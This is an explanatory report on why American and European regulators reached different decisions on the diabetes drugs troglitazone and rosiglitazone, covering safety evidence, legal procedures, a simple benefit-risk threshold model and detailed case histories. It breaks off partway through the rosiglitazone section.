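# When national drug regulators reach different withdrawal decisions on the same evidence

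## How regulators halt a medicine, and how two can differ on the same evidence

The diabetes drug troglitazone left the British market in 1997 over reports of liver injury, but American doctors kept prescribing it until 2000. In 2010 European authorities suspended rosiglitazone, a related drug, over heart risks, while the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed its sale under restrictions.

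Both cases are splits, in which two regulators acted differently on a medicine despite having essentially the same safety evidence. To sell a medicine in a territory, a company needs a licence, which is called a marketing authorisation in Europe and an approval in the United States. The FDA grants approvals in the United States. In the European Union, the European Commission grants EU-wide licences on the advice of the European Medicines Agency (EMA), and national agencies license many other medicines for their own countries. Britain's regulator in the 1990s was the Medicines Control Agency; since 2003 it has been the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA).

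Before licensing a medicine, a regulator judges whether its benefits outweigh its harms for the approved use. The regulator can reopen this judgment, called the benefit-risk balance, at any time. If the benefits no longer outweigh the harms, the result may be a halt, meaning any stop to sale or use that officials order or prompt. A withdrawal is permanent, while a suspension leaves the licence in place and the regulator can lift it if new evidence is good enough. A restriction is milder than either because the medicine stays on the market for certain patients or under certain conditions.

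### What the safety evidence can show

Regulators have to reassess medicines after licensing because the trials behind a licence are too small to catch rare harms. Suppose a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000, and the company tested it on 3,000 people. The expected number of cases is 0.3, and there is a 74% chance that the trials contain none. As a rule of thumb, if no case appears among n patients, the data rule out (with 95% confidence) only rates above roughly 3/n. For 3,000 patients that is one in 1,000, so a drug could cause liver failure ten times as often as in this example and still show no cases in its trials.

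Once the drug is on sale, the first sign of trouble is often a spontaneous report, in which a doctor, patient or company tells the regulator about a suspected side effect. These reports can come from anyone who takes the drug, and they come quickly, but they have no comparison group. That matters little for sudden liver failure, which is so rare in otherwise healthy people that a few dozen reports can be close to decisive. It matters much more for heart attacks in people with diabetes, because thousands would happen anyway and a doctor looking at one patient cannot tell whether the drug caused the attack. The number of reports also doesn't give the rate of harm, since doctors report only some of the cases they see. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, attribute this underreporting partly to forgetfulness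 and to doctors not knowing how the reporting systems work.

A cohort study supplies the missing comparison. Researchers follow people who take the drug and similar people who don't, often through insurance or hospital records, and count the events in each group. With several hundred thousand patients, they can measure even a fairly rare harm. But doctors don't prescribe at random. If they give a new drug mainly to patients who did badly on the old ones, its users are sicker from the start and the drug looks worse than it is. Researchers can adjust for such differences statistically, but only if somebody recorded them.

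In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the drug, which removes that bias, but size is a problem again. If a drug raises the yearly risk of a heart attack from 1% to 1.3%, a one-year trial with 2,000 patients in each arm would be expected to produce 20 heart attacks without the drug and 26 with it, a gap that could easily be due to chance. A meta-analysis pools many trials. Ten trials like this one would give 200 heart attacks against 260, and chance alone would produce a gap that wide only about once in 200 tries. But whoever pools the trials must choose which to include, how to handle those in which nobody had a heart attack, and whether to trust diagnoses that nobody checked, so two competent teams can start from the same trials and reach different answers. Even these ten trials together would yield only about two cases of the liver failure that affects one in 10,000 patients, so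 spontaneous reports may be most of the evidence a regulator ever gets on harms that rare.

Most withdrawals have rested on weak evidence. Onakpoya and colleagues examined 462 products withdrawn between 1953 and 2013 and graded the best evidence available before each was first withdrawn. For 330 of them (71%), it was case reports or something of similar rank. For another 56 it was reasoning from the drug's mechanism, for 43 it was non-randomised studies such as cohorts, for 27 randomised trials, and for 6 systematic reviews. Case reports have become a less common basis for withdrawal. They were the basis for 85% of withdrawals among products launched in the 1950s, but for only 9 of the 26 among products launched between 2000 and 2008, though that is a small group. The grades record what evidence existed, and a committee may have relied on something else. Still, for much of this history regulators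 had real doubt about whether the drug caused the harm, which left plenty of room for two of them to judge differently.

### The legal tools

American and European officials also work with different powers. The table sets out the main ones.

| Tool | Who acts | Legal basis | What it requires or does |
|---|---|---|---|
| **United States** | | | |
| Label change | FDA and company | Drug labelling rules | Adds a warning or narrows the approved use |
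| Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) | FDA | FDA Amendments Act of 2007 | Sets binding conditions on prescribing or supply |
| Withdrawal of approval | FDA, for the health secretary | Section 505(e) | Notice and a chance of a hearing come first |
| Immediate suspension of approval | Health secretary personally | Section 505(e) | "Imminent hazard"; the hearing comes afterwards |
| Suspension of a biologics licence | FDA commissioner | 21 CFR 601.6 | Grounds for revocation and a danger to health |
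| **European Union** | | | |
| Suspension, variation or revocation of an EU-wide licence | European Commission | Article 20 | EMA gives an opinion first |
| The same measures for national licences or a whole class of drugs | Commission or member states | Article 31 or 107i | EMA committees review the evidence first |
| Emergency suspension in one country | Member state | Articles 20(4), 31(3) and 107i(2) | Urgent need to protect health; lasts until the EU decision |

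In the United States, the health secretary must withdraw an ordinary drug's approval if the data show that the drug is unsafe under its approved conditions of use, according to section 505(e) in the Social Security Administration's text of the *Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* (1938). The secretary must also withdraw approval without proof of danger if new evidence, read together with the old, shows that the drug "is not shown to be safe", or if there is a lack of substantial evidence that the drug works.

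Withdrawal is slow because the company must first get notice and an opportunity for a hearing, and the approval stands in the meantime. The secretary can suspend the approval at once, and offer an expedited hearing, after finding an "imminent hazard to the public health". Congress barred the secretary from delegating this power, so FDA officials cannot use it, and secretaries have rarely used it.

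Biologics, which include vaccines, come under different rules. According to FDA's *License Revocation or Suspension*, a chapter in an older agency manual, the commissioner can suspend a licence immediately on "reasonable grounds to believe" that a ground for revocation exists and creates a danger to health. One such ground, in the electronic Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR's *§ 601.5 Revocation of license*), is that the product "is not safe and effective for all of its intended uses". After a suspension, according to the text of section 601.6 at FindLaw, a legal reference site, the commissioner must either move to revoke the licence or, if the manufacturer agrees, hold revocation in abeyance while the two sides resolve the matter. Under eCFR's *§ 601.9 Licenses; reissuance*, the FDA can reinstate the licence once the manufacturer shows that it meets the requirements. American officials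 can therefore stop a vaccine much faster than a pill, so a quick halt is weaker evidence of alarm for a vaccine than for a pill.

In Europe the procedure depends mostly on who licensed the product and how urgent the matter is. EMA's *Questions and answers* on the urgent Union procedure (Article 107i) explain when each procedure applies. The urgent procedure starts automatically when safety monitoring leads a member state or the Commission to consider suspending or revoking a licence, or banning supply. The product must be licensed in more than one member state; otherwise the one country involved handles the problem alone. If only EU-wide licences are affected, Article 20 applies instead. Article 31 covers less urgent cases, such as a new restriction on use, where the interests of the Union are involved.

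*Directive 2001/83/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2001) sets out the steps of the urgent procedure. The EMA's drug safety committee, the Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee (PRAC), has 60 days to make a recommendation, which can range from no action to revoking the licence. If an EU-wide licence is involved, the recommendation goes to the Committee for Medicinal Products for Human Use (CHMP), which has 30 days to adopt an opinion before the Commission decides. If all the licences are national, a group of member state representatives takes the CHMP's place, and the Commission decides only if that group cannot reach consensus.

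The EU rules provide for disagreement among experts reviewing the same evidence. The PRAC must record divergent positions and the grounds for them, and the CHMP must explain in detail its scientific reasons for departing from a PRAC recommendation.

Under Article 20 of Regulation (EC) No 726/2004 (consolidated version, EUR-Lex, 2022), a member state can suspend the use of an EU-licensed medicine on its own territory without waiting for an EU decision, if urgent action is essential to protect human health or the environment. It must give the Commission and the EMA its reasons by the next working day, and the Commission must open a review immediately. The national suspension can stay in force until the final decision, so member states can legally differ on a medicine, but only temporarily.

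These article numbers will not last, because the EU is replacing its medicines law. The new package is due to enter into force on 23 December 2026, according to *EU's new pharmaceutical legislation to enter into force this month* (2026) from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff. The new rules will apply from 2028, according to the timeline in EMA's *Reform of the EU pharmaceutical legislation*. In the Council of the European Union's *Comments from the delegations* (2025), Austria quotes a draft under which authorities must suspend, revoke or vary a licence if they consider that the medicine is harmful, lacks efficacy or has an unfavourable benefit-risk balance. The final wording may differ.

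The FDA can also take an informal route, which can leave little written record. Under eCFR's *§ 314.150 Withdrawal of approval of an application or abbreviated application*, it may tell a company that a problem looks serious enough for the drug to come off the market, and ask it to give up its hearing and remove the product "voluntarily". If the company agrees, the FDA withdraws the approval without a hearing to test the evidence, and publishes a notice briefly summarizing both sides' views of the reasons. A company may also agree for its own reasons, such as falling sales or the threat of lawsuits, which makes it hard to tell afterwards whether the FDA's judgment or the company's led to the withdrawal.

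Article 14b of the EU regulation requires the holder of an EU-wide licence to notify the EMA of any withdrawal, give its reasons, and declare whether it acted on safety or efficacy grounds. Under Article 107i, a company triggers the urgent procedure when it tells a member state or the Commission that it has withdrawn a product over safety concerns. A company's own decision can therefore lead to an official review of every product with the same ingredient.

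### How much evidence two regulators share

"The same evidence" can mean several things. In the strictest sense, both regulators hold the same raw data, such as patient-by-patient trial records or individual case reports. Disagreements within the EU probably come closest to this, because a member state that raises a concern under Article 107i must give the EMA all its relevant scientific information and any assessment it has made.

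Regulators said to have the same evidence often share only part of it. Both may have read the same published analyses, such as a meta-analysis, while only one has the underlying trial records and can redo the calculations. If they then disagree, the cause may be that one reanalysed the data, rather than any difference in values or law.

In the loosest sense of sharing evidence, two regulators start from the same safety signal, but more reports arrive before one of them acts. For example, both learn at about the same time that a drug may damage the liver. One halts it, and the other halts it two years later, with many more cases on file. The later decision rests on new evidence, so a report must explain why the second regulator waited, especially early on, when both had nearly the same evidence.

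Article 16 of the EU regulation requires the holder of an EU-wide licence to tell the EMA and the Commission immediately if any country where it markets the medicine prohibits or restricts it. A European authority that keeps such a drug on the market after a foreign halt should therefore know about the halt, so ignorance is seldom a good explanation for its decision.

Two regulators may settle on different actions, such as a suspension and a restriction, or they may take the same action on different dates. These cases can be impossible to tell apart while they are happening, since a regulator that keeps a drug today may withdraw it next year. Slow procedure or a wish for more data can explain a delay, but neither explains very well why a disagreement would persist after both regulators have finished their reviews.

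### The threshold rule

A simple calculation shows why two regulators can have the same evidence, interpret it the same way, and still make opposite decisions.

Let p be the probability that the drug does more harm than good, and let h be the size of the net harm if it does. If it does not, patients get a net benefit b. Both are measured against what would happen without the drug, so withdrawing it has a value of zero. Keeping it has an expected value of

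(1 − p)b − ph.

Withdrawal is the better choice when this is negative, that is, when ph > (1 − p)b. Solving for p gives the rule: withdraw when

p > b/(b + h).

Two regulators can both believe p = 0.4, put the harm at h = 1, and reach opposite decisions without either making a mistake. In the first country, doctors have little else to prescribe, so b = 1. The threshold is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5, and the regulator keeps the drug, with an expected gain of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. In the second country, good alternatives are available and patients lose less without the drug, so b = 0.5. The threshold is 0.5/1.5, or about 0.33, and the regulator withdraws the drug because keeping it would mean an expected loss of 0.1.

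With these values, the two regulators disagree only when p is between 0.33 and 0.5. Both keep the drug if p is lower and withdraw it if p is higher. If the rule is roughly right, regulators should disagree mostly when the evidence is middling, and their disagreements should tend to end as it becomes more conclusive.

The same calculation can include the legal tools. Suppose that forcing a drug off the market imposes a burden c, in hearings, staff time and months of delay. The threshold becomes (b + c)/(b + h). For the country with good alternatives, c = 0.2 raises it from 0.33 to 0.47, so at p = 0.4 the regulator now leaves the drug on the market. Two countries with identical patients and beliefs could therefore reach different decisions simply because one has a quicker procedure.

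A restriction can also lead regulators to the same decision. Suppose it preserves half of the benefit and lets through a fifth of the harm. At p = 0.4, it is worth 0.22 to the country with few alternatives, slightly more than the 0.20 from leaving the drug unrestricted. It is worth 0.07 to the country with good alternatives, where withdrawal is worth zero. Both regulators should therefore restrict the drug, but only if doctors follow the conditions. If the second regulator expects half of the harm to get through, the restriction is worth −0.05 there and withdrawal is again the better choice.

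No statute requires a regulator to write down p, b or h, and committees seldom put numbers on them. The rule is also crude, because it treats all patients as alike and the decision as final, although a suspension is not final. It is mainly useful as a warning that opposite decisions don't by themselves show that the regulators disagreed about the science. They may have judged p differently, or agreed on p but been deciding for different patients.

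## Troglitazone: withdrawn in Britain in 1997 and in the United States in 2000

Troglitazone was a pill for type 2 diabetes, in which the body responds poorly to its own insulin. It was the first of the glitazones, a class of drugs that improve that response. Warner-Lambert's Parke-Davis division sold it in the United States as Rezulin, and Glaxo Wellcome sold it in Britain as Romozin. The FDA approved the drug on 29 January 1997 after a six-month review, and American sales began in March.

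The trials had already shown signs that troglitazone could injure the liver. Damaged liver cells leak an enzyme called ALT into the blood, and in the North American trials ALT rose above three times the normal limit in 48 of 2,510 patients on troglitazone (1.9%), against 0.6% of patients on placebo. Sidney Wolfe ran the health research group at Public Citizen, a consumer organisation that wanted the drug banned. In *Testimony Advising the FDA to Withdraw Troglitazone (Rezulin)*, he reported that ten patients went above ten times the limit, and five of those went above 20 times. He noted that the patients with the worst readings all recovered, because the trial doctors were testing them closely and stopped the drug at once. The first American label did not instruct doctors outside the trials to run liver tests.

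### British sales end after two months

Britain licensed troglitazone on 31 July 1997, and Glaxo Wellcome launched it in October. By then about 500,000 Americans had taken it, according to FDA's *Rezulin Labeling Changes* (1997), and reports of liver injury were coming in from the United States and Japan. The FDA knew of 35 such reports in late October. It asked doctors for more, and by 1 December it had about 150.

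Glaxo stopped selling troglitazone in Britain in 1997. Laurance (1997) reported in *Diabetes drug withdrawn* that the company knew of 130 cases of liver damage and six deaths, all in the United States and Japan. About 5,000 British patients were taking the drug.

Glaxo stopped selling troglitazone in Britain voluntarily, in consultation with the Medicines Control Agency, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Britain Rejects Diabetes Pill Rezulin's Return*. The government did not formally ban the drug. Glaxo described the withdrawal as a pause while it examined the data, but the drug never came back. Gale explains in the editorial *Morlocks and Eloi* that Britain was handling the drug's application for the rest of Europe, so patients elsewhere in Europe never got it. Gale is a diabetes specialist who has testified as an expert witness in lawsuits over the drug.

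American officials had almost the same figures. Wolfe later told the FDA's advisers that on 26 November Murray Lumpkin, deputy head of the FDA's drug centre, had written a memo to its director, Janet Woodcock, about 135 serious liver cases reported to the British government, 110 of them American and 25 Japanese. Yet on the day Glaxo stopped sales, the FDA announced only stronger warnings and more frequent liver tests. The FDA's *Patient Testing and Labeling Strengthened for Rezulin* (1997) maintained that the benefits still outweighed the risks for "appropriately selected and monitored" patients. Business Week's *Rezulin* (1997) argued that the FDA had made the right decision.

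In a letter to doctors, Warner-Lambert (1997) argued that publicity had generated the extra reports and that they did not mean liver injury had become more frequent. The argument has some force, because the FDA had just asked doctors to send in reports. But the company also told doctors they would be "reassured". In reply to questions from Congress, the FDA (1999) said that its staff had not reviewed the letter beforehand, thought it downplayed the danger, and had asked the company to send another.

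### Liver tests as a substitute for withdrawal

The American plan was to catch liver damage early by testing patients regularly. If ALT rose before the liver failed, doctors could stop the drug in time, as the trial doctors had done. The FDA and the company repeatedly tightened the testing advice on the label.

| Label change | Recommended liver tests | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
| October–November 1997 | During the first two months, then every three months | First prominent liver warning |
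| December 1997 | At the start, monthly for six months, then every two months for the rest of the year | More prominent warning |
| July 1998 | At the start, monthly for eight months, then every two months for the rest of the year | Patients with moderately raised ALT should not start |
| June 1999 | At the start, monthly for a year, then quarterly | No longer for use as a first drug on its own |

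Few doctors followed the schedule. Wolfe presented Public Citizen's data on 160 patients at one teaching hospital. Of the 91 who started the drug after the first label change, only 36 (40%) had a liver test at the start. The rate was also 40% among those who started after the third change. Twenty-one of the 91 started after the second change and took the drug for at least six months. Under the label, they should have had seven tests in that time, but none had all seven, six had none, and the average was two.

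This was a small sample from one hospital, and Public Citizen was campaigning against the drug, but researchers outside the campaign found much the same thing. In *A Retrospective Review of Thiazolidinediones with Development of a Troglitazone Conversion Protocol*, Lindsey, Graham and McMurphy (2003) checked charts at a Veterans Affairs hospital and found that there too 40% of troglitazone patients had a starting test, and only 6% had all the later ones. Testing was less common among 7,226 Ohio patients on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes. In *Impact of regulatory labeling for troglitazone and rosiglitazone on hepatic enzyme monitoring*, Cluxton, Li and colleagues (2005) found that under 9% of these patients had a starting test before the warnings. The share rose to 14% after the first two letters to doctors and peaked at about 26%.

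Better compliance with monthly testing might not have helped much, because the damage could develop between tests. David Graham, an FDA epidemiologist, reviewed 43 cases of liver failure for the agency's advisers in March 1999. According to *Troglitazone to remain on shelves for now*, a report of the hearing, ALT was a clear warning sign in only 12 of them, and those 12 patients went from normal ALT to irreversible liver failure in four to 34 days. Graham estimated that monthly testing would miss as many as 75% of liver failures, according to *FDA panel says Rezulin should not be used as monotherapy* (1999).

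Two people taking troglitazone in trials died despite regular liver tests. Audrey LaRue Jones, a schoolteacher without diabetes, was in a government trial of diabetes prevention and died in May 1998 after an unsuccessful liver transplant. The trial's organisers stopped giving the drug the next month, but American doctors continued to prescribe it. The second patient was in one of Warner-Lambert's own trials and had also been tested as the FDA advised.

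In a letter to Congress in February 1999, the FDA defended monitoring by arguing that most of the reported deaths had occurred in patients whose doctors had not monitored them properly, so more testing should reduce the number. This is weak evidence, because if only 6% of patients had all their tests, as at the Veterans Affairs hospital, about 94% of the deaths would occur among the others even if testing did nothing. To learn whether testing worked, the FDA needed to compare the death rate in monitored patients with the rate in the rest, but it did not know how many patients were in either group. It acknowledged in the same letter that it had no data on compliance, more than a year after making liver tests its main safeguard. A study had begun collecting such data only in December 1998.

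### March 1999: two reviews in the same week

In 1999, Glaxo applied to bring troglitazone back to Britain with more liver monitoring as a condition, and the Medicines Control Agency refused. Until then, the split could be seen as a difference between two companies, because Glaxo had given up the drug, Warner-Lambert had not, and neither regulator had forced either company's decision.

The British agency said that even with the proposed safety conditions, the company's data "did not give assurance" that the benefits could be made to outweigh the risks, according to a Glaxo statement quoted by the Los Angeles Times. So the agency considered monitoring, the American solution, and rejected it. By then the drug had been in wide use for two years, and there was much more evidence than in 1997.

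The FDA's advisory committee met the same week, on 26 March. The Los Angeles Times' *FDA Advised to Restrict Rezulin Use for Diabetes* reported that the committee voted 8 to 4 to recommend ending the use of troglitazone on its own. It voted 12 to 0 and 11 to 1, respectively, to support continued use with insulin and with sulfonylureas, an older class of pills that make the pancreas release more insulin. (*Troglitazone to remain on shelves for now* instead gives 8 to 4 as the vote in favour of combined use.) The medical reason for the distinction was that the drug worked much less well on its own, while the danger to the liver remained.

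Much of the hearing was about how often the drug caused liver failure. Graham estimated one case in every 1,800 patients, and Warner-Lambert estimated one in 57,000. A large part of the gap came from different assumptions about unreported cases. Graham believed that doctors reported only about 10% of liver failures, which would make the true count ten times the reported one. The company thought the reported share was far higher. The FDA had told Congress a month earlier that it had no estimate of this share, but that publicity might have made underreporting less severe than usual. The company's figure looks too low even if doctors reported every case. The FDA had verified 43 liver failures, and by the company's account just over a million patients had taken the drug, which comes to roughly one in 25,000. Warner-Lambert probably left out some of the cases the FDA had verified.

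Wolfe reached a figure near Graham's by a different method. Five of the 2,510 trial patients, or one in 500, had ALT above 20 times the upper limit of normal. If a fifth of such patients developed liver failure when nobody was testing them, the rate of liver failure would be one in 2,500. Wolfe guessed the proportion of one fifth after the deaths had occurred, but the calculation shows that data from before the approval were compatible with a high rate.

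The committee largely rejected Graham's estimate, according to the Los Angeles Times (1999). A representative of the American Diabetes Association had told the committee that no other approved drug worked the same way and that troglitazone had helped many patients whom other treatments had failed. Two officers of the Endocrine Society, a body of hormone specialists, had written to the FDA that the drug was essential for some patients. The committee's independence was open to question because the FDA had granted four of its 12 voting members waivers for possible conflicts of interest without disclosing the details.

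The FDA took the committee's advice. In June 1999, it limited the drug to patients whose diabetes other treatments did not control (FDA, *New Labeling and Use Changes for Rezulin*, 1999). It also approved a new use, in combination with two established diabetes pills, a sulfonylurea and metformin.

The two agencies therefore disagreed even after both had reviewed the drug with about two years of American experience available, so a difference in timing can't explain the disagreement. But they faced somewhat different questions. In Britain the drug was off the market and Glaxo had to persuade the regulator to let it return, so doubt counted against the drug. In the United States it was on sale, and in practice doubt counted in its favour. American law did not require this, since the health secretary must also withdraw a drug that new evidence leaves "not shown to be safe".

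### The American withdrawal and the count of deaths

On 21 March 2000 the FDA asked Warner-Lambert to take troglitazone off the market, and the company agreed the same day. The withdrawal followed the informal route, without a hearing. According to BioCentury's *Warner-Lambert discontinues Rezulin sales* (2000), the company still believed that the drug's benefits outweighed its risks, and it blamed sensational media reports for making informed decisions impossible.

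The Los Angeles Times' *Diabetes Drug Rezulin Pulled Off the Market* (2000) reported that the FDA had by then counted 90 liver failures, including 63 deaths. Other published figures differ widely, mostly because they count different things.

| Source | Deaths | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| FDA, February 1999 | 33 | Deaths that the FDA associated with the drug, out of 100 reported liver deaths; eight were in Japan |
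| Los Angeles Times, March 1999 | 155 | All reported deaths with troglitazone as a suspect drug; 91 were liver-related |
| Graham, March 1999 | 28 | Deaths among 43 liver failures that the FDA had verified |
| Los Angeles Times, March 2000 | 63 | Deaths among 90 liver failures that the FDA considered possibly or probably due to the drug |
| Gale, from the FDA's final report of December 2000 | 66 | Deaths among 94 cases of acute liver failure reported by March 2000 |

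Some accounts give a figure of 70, which combines 63 deaths with seven patients who survived after a liver transplant. California Healthline's *REZULIN*, a digest of press coverage, reports ten transplants among the same 90 cases. The two counts would agree if three transplant patients died and were already included in the 63, and the final report does list three deaths after transplants. The death count appeared to fall from 33 in February 1999 to 28 in March, probably because the earlier count included Japan.

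None of these is an estimate of how many people the drug killed. The FDA's final report, which Graham drafted, estimated about one case of acute liver failure per 1,000 patients per year of use, against about one per million in the general population. It also concluded that monitoring probably would not have prevented many of the cases, or perhaps any. Others thought the true rate was considerably lower, and Gale notes that the margin of error was wide. But even if Graham had overstated the rate tenfold, it would still be 100 times the background rate.

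### The FDA's reason, tested against the British decision

The FDA (2000) explained the timing of its decision by the arrival of two other glitazones, rosiglitazone (Avandia) and pioglitazone (Actos), both approved the previous year. After the two drugs had been on sale for up to nine months, the FDA concluded that they offered the same benefits as troglitazone with less risk to the liver. Woodcock said the agency was now confident that patients had safer alternatives.

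This is a reasonable account of why the FDA acted in 2000 and not in 1999. Under the threshold rule, a good alternative justifies withdrawal on weaker evidence of harm. The agency also needed some months of sales to see whether the new drugs damaged the liver too. At least one FDA doctor, Robert Misbin, thought the wait was too long. He had supported keeping the drug in March 1999 but changed his mind that summer as reports mounted and the new drugs came on sale. CBS News reports that his superiors disagreed, and that in March 2000 he wrote to members of Congress asking for an investigation.

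The British decision shows that a regulator could reject troglitazone without another glitazone to replace it. No other glitazone was on the market when Glaxo stopped sales in 1997, and British patients went back to older treatments. The Medicines Control Agency confirmed the judgment in March 1999, before the FDA had approved either of the two newer glitazones. American doctors had the same older treatments, including metformin, so the disagreement must have been partly about what troglitazone added to them. The British authorities compared the drug with everything else a doctor could prescribe, while the FDA gave great weight to patients whom other drugs had failed, for whom it considered only another glitazone a full replacement.

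Gale thinks that troglitazone had no unique advantage over existing treatments and attributes American enthusiasm for it to metformin's late arrival there. The FDA had kept metformin off the American market for 25 years, so doctors there had long had little to offer besides sulfonylureas and insulin. A new kind of pill looked more valuable to them than to doctors who had used metformin for decades. This explanation is plausible, and it would mean that the disagreement over troglitazone came partly from an earlier one over metformin. It is less convincing for 1999, when metformin was a top-selling diabetes pill in the United States.

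### Markets, companies and the Gueriguian dispute

Far more people took troglitazone in the United States than in Britain. Glaxo had to move about 5,000 people to other drugs after two months at most, whereas about 600,000 Americans had taken troglitazone by December 1997. A larger market makes withdrawal more disruptive and creates a large group of satisfied doctors and patients who will speak up for the drug. It doesn't change the balance of benefit and harm for an individual patient, because total benefits and total harms both grow with the number of users. Japan also fits the pattern of later withdrawal where use was widespread. It had about 200,000 users and several of the first deaths, but sales there ended only after the American withdrawal, according to *With demise of Rezulin, FDA suggests alternatives*.

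The companies' interests also differed. The Pharma Letter's *Glaxo Wellcome suspends troglitazone availability* reported that Warner-Lambert shares lost nearly a fifth of their value on news of the British halt, while Glaxo's rose. By March 2000 American sales had passed $1.8 billion. Because both withdrawals were formally voluntary, it mattered a lot whether the company wanted to fight. Glaxo gave up the drug quickly when it had little to lose. But commercial interest can't explain Britain's refusal in 1999 to allow the drug back, because by then Glaxo wanted to sell it again.

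Some critics point instead to how the FDA approved the drug. John Gueriguian, the medical officer who first reviewed it, thought it offered little over existing treatments and worried about its effects on the liver and heart. Gale writes that Gueriguian recommended rejection in October 1996, that Warner-Lambert complained about his "intemperate" language, and that the FDA took him off the review in November and removed his report from the file. The advisers who voted for approval in December did not see the report. When members of Congress asked, the FDA said that Gueriguian had not completed his review and that the agency had afterwards reviewed the drug thoroughly. It declined to say why it had removed him or whether he had recommended rejection, calling these confidential and personnel matters. At least four other FDA doctors had supported approval, though they later said the company's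 claims had persuaded them.

The episode damages the FDA's claim to have judged the drug impartially, but it explains less of the difference between the British and American decisions than it seems to. Britain had also licensed troglitazone, and the drug was withdrawn there within months. A fuller hearing in 1996 might not have kept it off the American market. According to California Healthline, three of the eight advisers told the Los Angeles Times that they had not known of the liver complications, but would still have recommended approval with a warning to doctors to monitor the liver. American doctors would then have had the advice on liver tests from the first day of sales, about eight months sooner, but most would probably have ignored it.

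## Rosiglitazone: suspended in Europe and restricted in the United States in 2010

When the FDA asked for troglitazone's removal in 2000, it considered rosiglitazone one of two safer drugs. GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), Glaxo Wellcome's successor, sold rosiglitazone as Avandia, and sales reached $3.2 billion in 2006, according to AJMC, an American journal on managed care. The concern about rosiglitazone was its effect on the heart, whereas the concern about troglitazone had been its effect on the liver.

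On 23 September 2010 the EMA and the FDA announced their decisions simultaneously. The EMA recommended suspending rosiglitazone, while the FDA kept it on sale but limited new use to patients who had run out of alternatives. EMA officials told reporters that the agencies had been in extensive contact and used the same data, according to The Hospitalist's *EMA Suspends Rosiglitazone; Defends Time Taken*. Timing and missing information therefore explain much less of the disagreement here than they did with troglitazone.

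### Different licences on similar data

The FDA approved rosiglitazone in May 1999 as a first-line drug for type 2 diabetes, alone or with metformin. The same year, the EMA's committee on human medicines, the CHMP, rejected a request for first-line use. The European licence of 2000 allowed doctors only to add rosiglitazone to metformin or a sulfonylurea. Pouwels and van Grootheest (2012), in *The rosiglitazone decision process at FDA and EMA*, found the difference remarkable because the two agencies had similar data. The EMA thought the company had not adequately shown that the drug worked on its own, and it was unsure about the drug's effects on the heart.

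In the trials before approval, patients on rosiglitazone had more ischaemic events (heart problems caused by poor blood supply, such as angina or a heart attack) than the comparison group. Nissen (2013), in *Rosiglitazone*, gives a hazard ratio of 1.8, or 1.8 times the comparison group's rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.9 to 3.6. The data were therefore compatible with anything from a slightly lower rate to more than triple the rate.

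Glitazones also make the body retain fluid, which can cause heart failure. The European licence ruled out rosiglitazone for anyone with a history of heart failure and for anyone taking insulin, because early trial results showed more heart failure in patients taking both drugs. The first American label excluded neither group, though the FDA did not yet have the results of the insulin trials. The EMA also made GSK commit to a long trial of heart outcomes, later known as RECORD. The FDA did not require a heart trial until 2007.

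The two agencies then swapped positions on combining rosiglitazone with insulin. The FDA refused to approve the combination in 2001 because a small improvement in blood sugar did not justify the extra risk to the heart. Its reviewers wanted longer trials showing fewer complications and deaths. In 2003 it approved the combination without those trials, although the reviewers still believed it raised the risk of cardiac events. In 2007 an FDA meta-analysis again linked the combination to heart failure and ischaemia, and the agency warned doctors against it. At the end of that year the EMA lifted its ban on the combination.

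This left the two labels much alike, but the EMA had relaxed its rule just as the evidence against the combination was growing. Greater caution among European regulators therefore does not by itself explain the events of 2010.

### The evidence on heart attacks

GSK gave regulators the first sizeable analysis, which pooled 42 trials with 14,237 patients and found a hazard ratio of 1.31 for ischaemic events (confidence interval 1.01 to 1.70). The EMA added this result to the European product information in 2006, according to its *Assessment report for AVAGLIM* (2010), which sets out the reasoning for all three European products containing rosiglitazone.

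The public controversy began in May 2007, when Steven Nissen and Kathy Wolski of the Cleveland Clinic published a meta-analysis that also covered 42 trials. They estimated that the odds of a heart attack were 43% higher on rosiglitazone and the odds of cardiovascular death 64% higher, according to BioCentury's *Avandia rosiglitazone regulatory update*. The confidence interval for heart attacks (1.03 to 1.98) just excluded an odds ratio of 1, which would mean no effect, but the interval for deaths (0.98 to 2.74) included it. According to Pouwels and van Grootheest, the analysis was possible only because GSK had been forced to post its recent trial results online.

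Most of these trials were short and designed to measure blood sugar, and most had no systematic process for confirming reported heart attacks. Nissen and Wolski published an update in June 2010 with 56 trials and about 35,500 patients, but 15 of the trials reported no heart attacks. The odds ratio for heart attacks fell to 1.28 and was still barely statistically significant. The odds ratio for cardiovascular death fell to 1.03, so the apparent increase in risk had nearly disappeared. Most of that fall came from one trial, RECORD. Without it, the odds ratio for cardiovascular death would have been 1.46.

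The FDA did its own analyses of patient-level data for its advisers in July 2010. It pooled 52 rosiglitazone trials and, separately, 29 trials of pioglitazone, the other glitazone still on sale. The odds ratio for heart attacks was 1.80 for rosiglitazone and 0.91 for pioglitazone. This contrast depends on few events. In the rosiglitazone trials, there were 45 heart attacks among 10,039 patients on the drug and 20 among 6,956 in the comparison groups. At the comparison groups' rate, about 29 of the rosiglitazone patients would have had one anyway, so the crude excess was about 16 heart attacks.

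The two sets of trials also differed. In the rosiglitazone set, 81% of patients were in trials against placebo, compared with 39% in the pioglitazone set, and treatment lasted 188 days on average, compared with 265. Even ignoring those differences, the comparison is inconclusive. Dividing 1.80 by 0.91 suggests that rosiglitazone doubles the odds of a heart attack relative to pioglitazone, but a rough 95% interval for this ratio runs from 0.9 to 4.3.

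RECORD was the only large trial designed to test rosiglitazone's effect on the heart. It followed 4,447 patients for an average of 5.5 years. All were already taking metformin or a sulfonylurea, and researchers randomly assigned them to add either rosiglitazone or whichever of those two drugs they were not already taking. RECORD was a non-inferiority trial, intended to show that rosiglitazone did not increase the risk of cardiovascular death or cardiovascular hospital admission by more than 20%. There were 321 such events on rosiglitazone and 323 in the comparison group. The hazard ratio was 0.99, with an upper confidence limit of 1.16, which was within the 20% margin.

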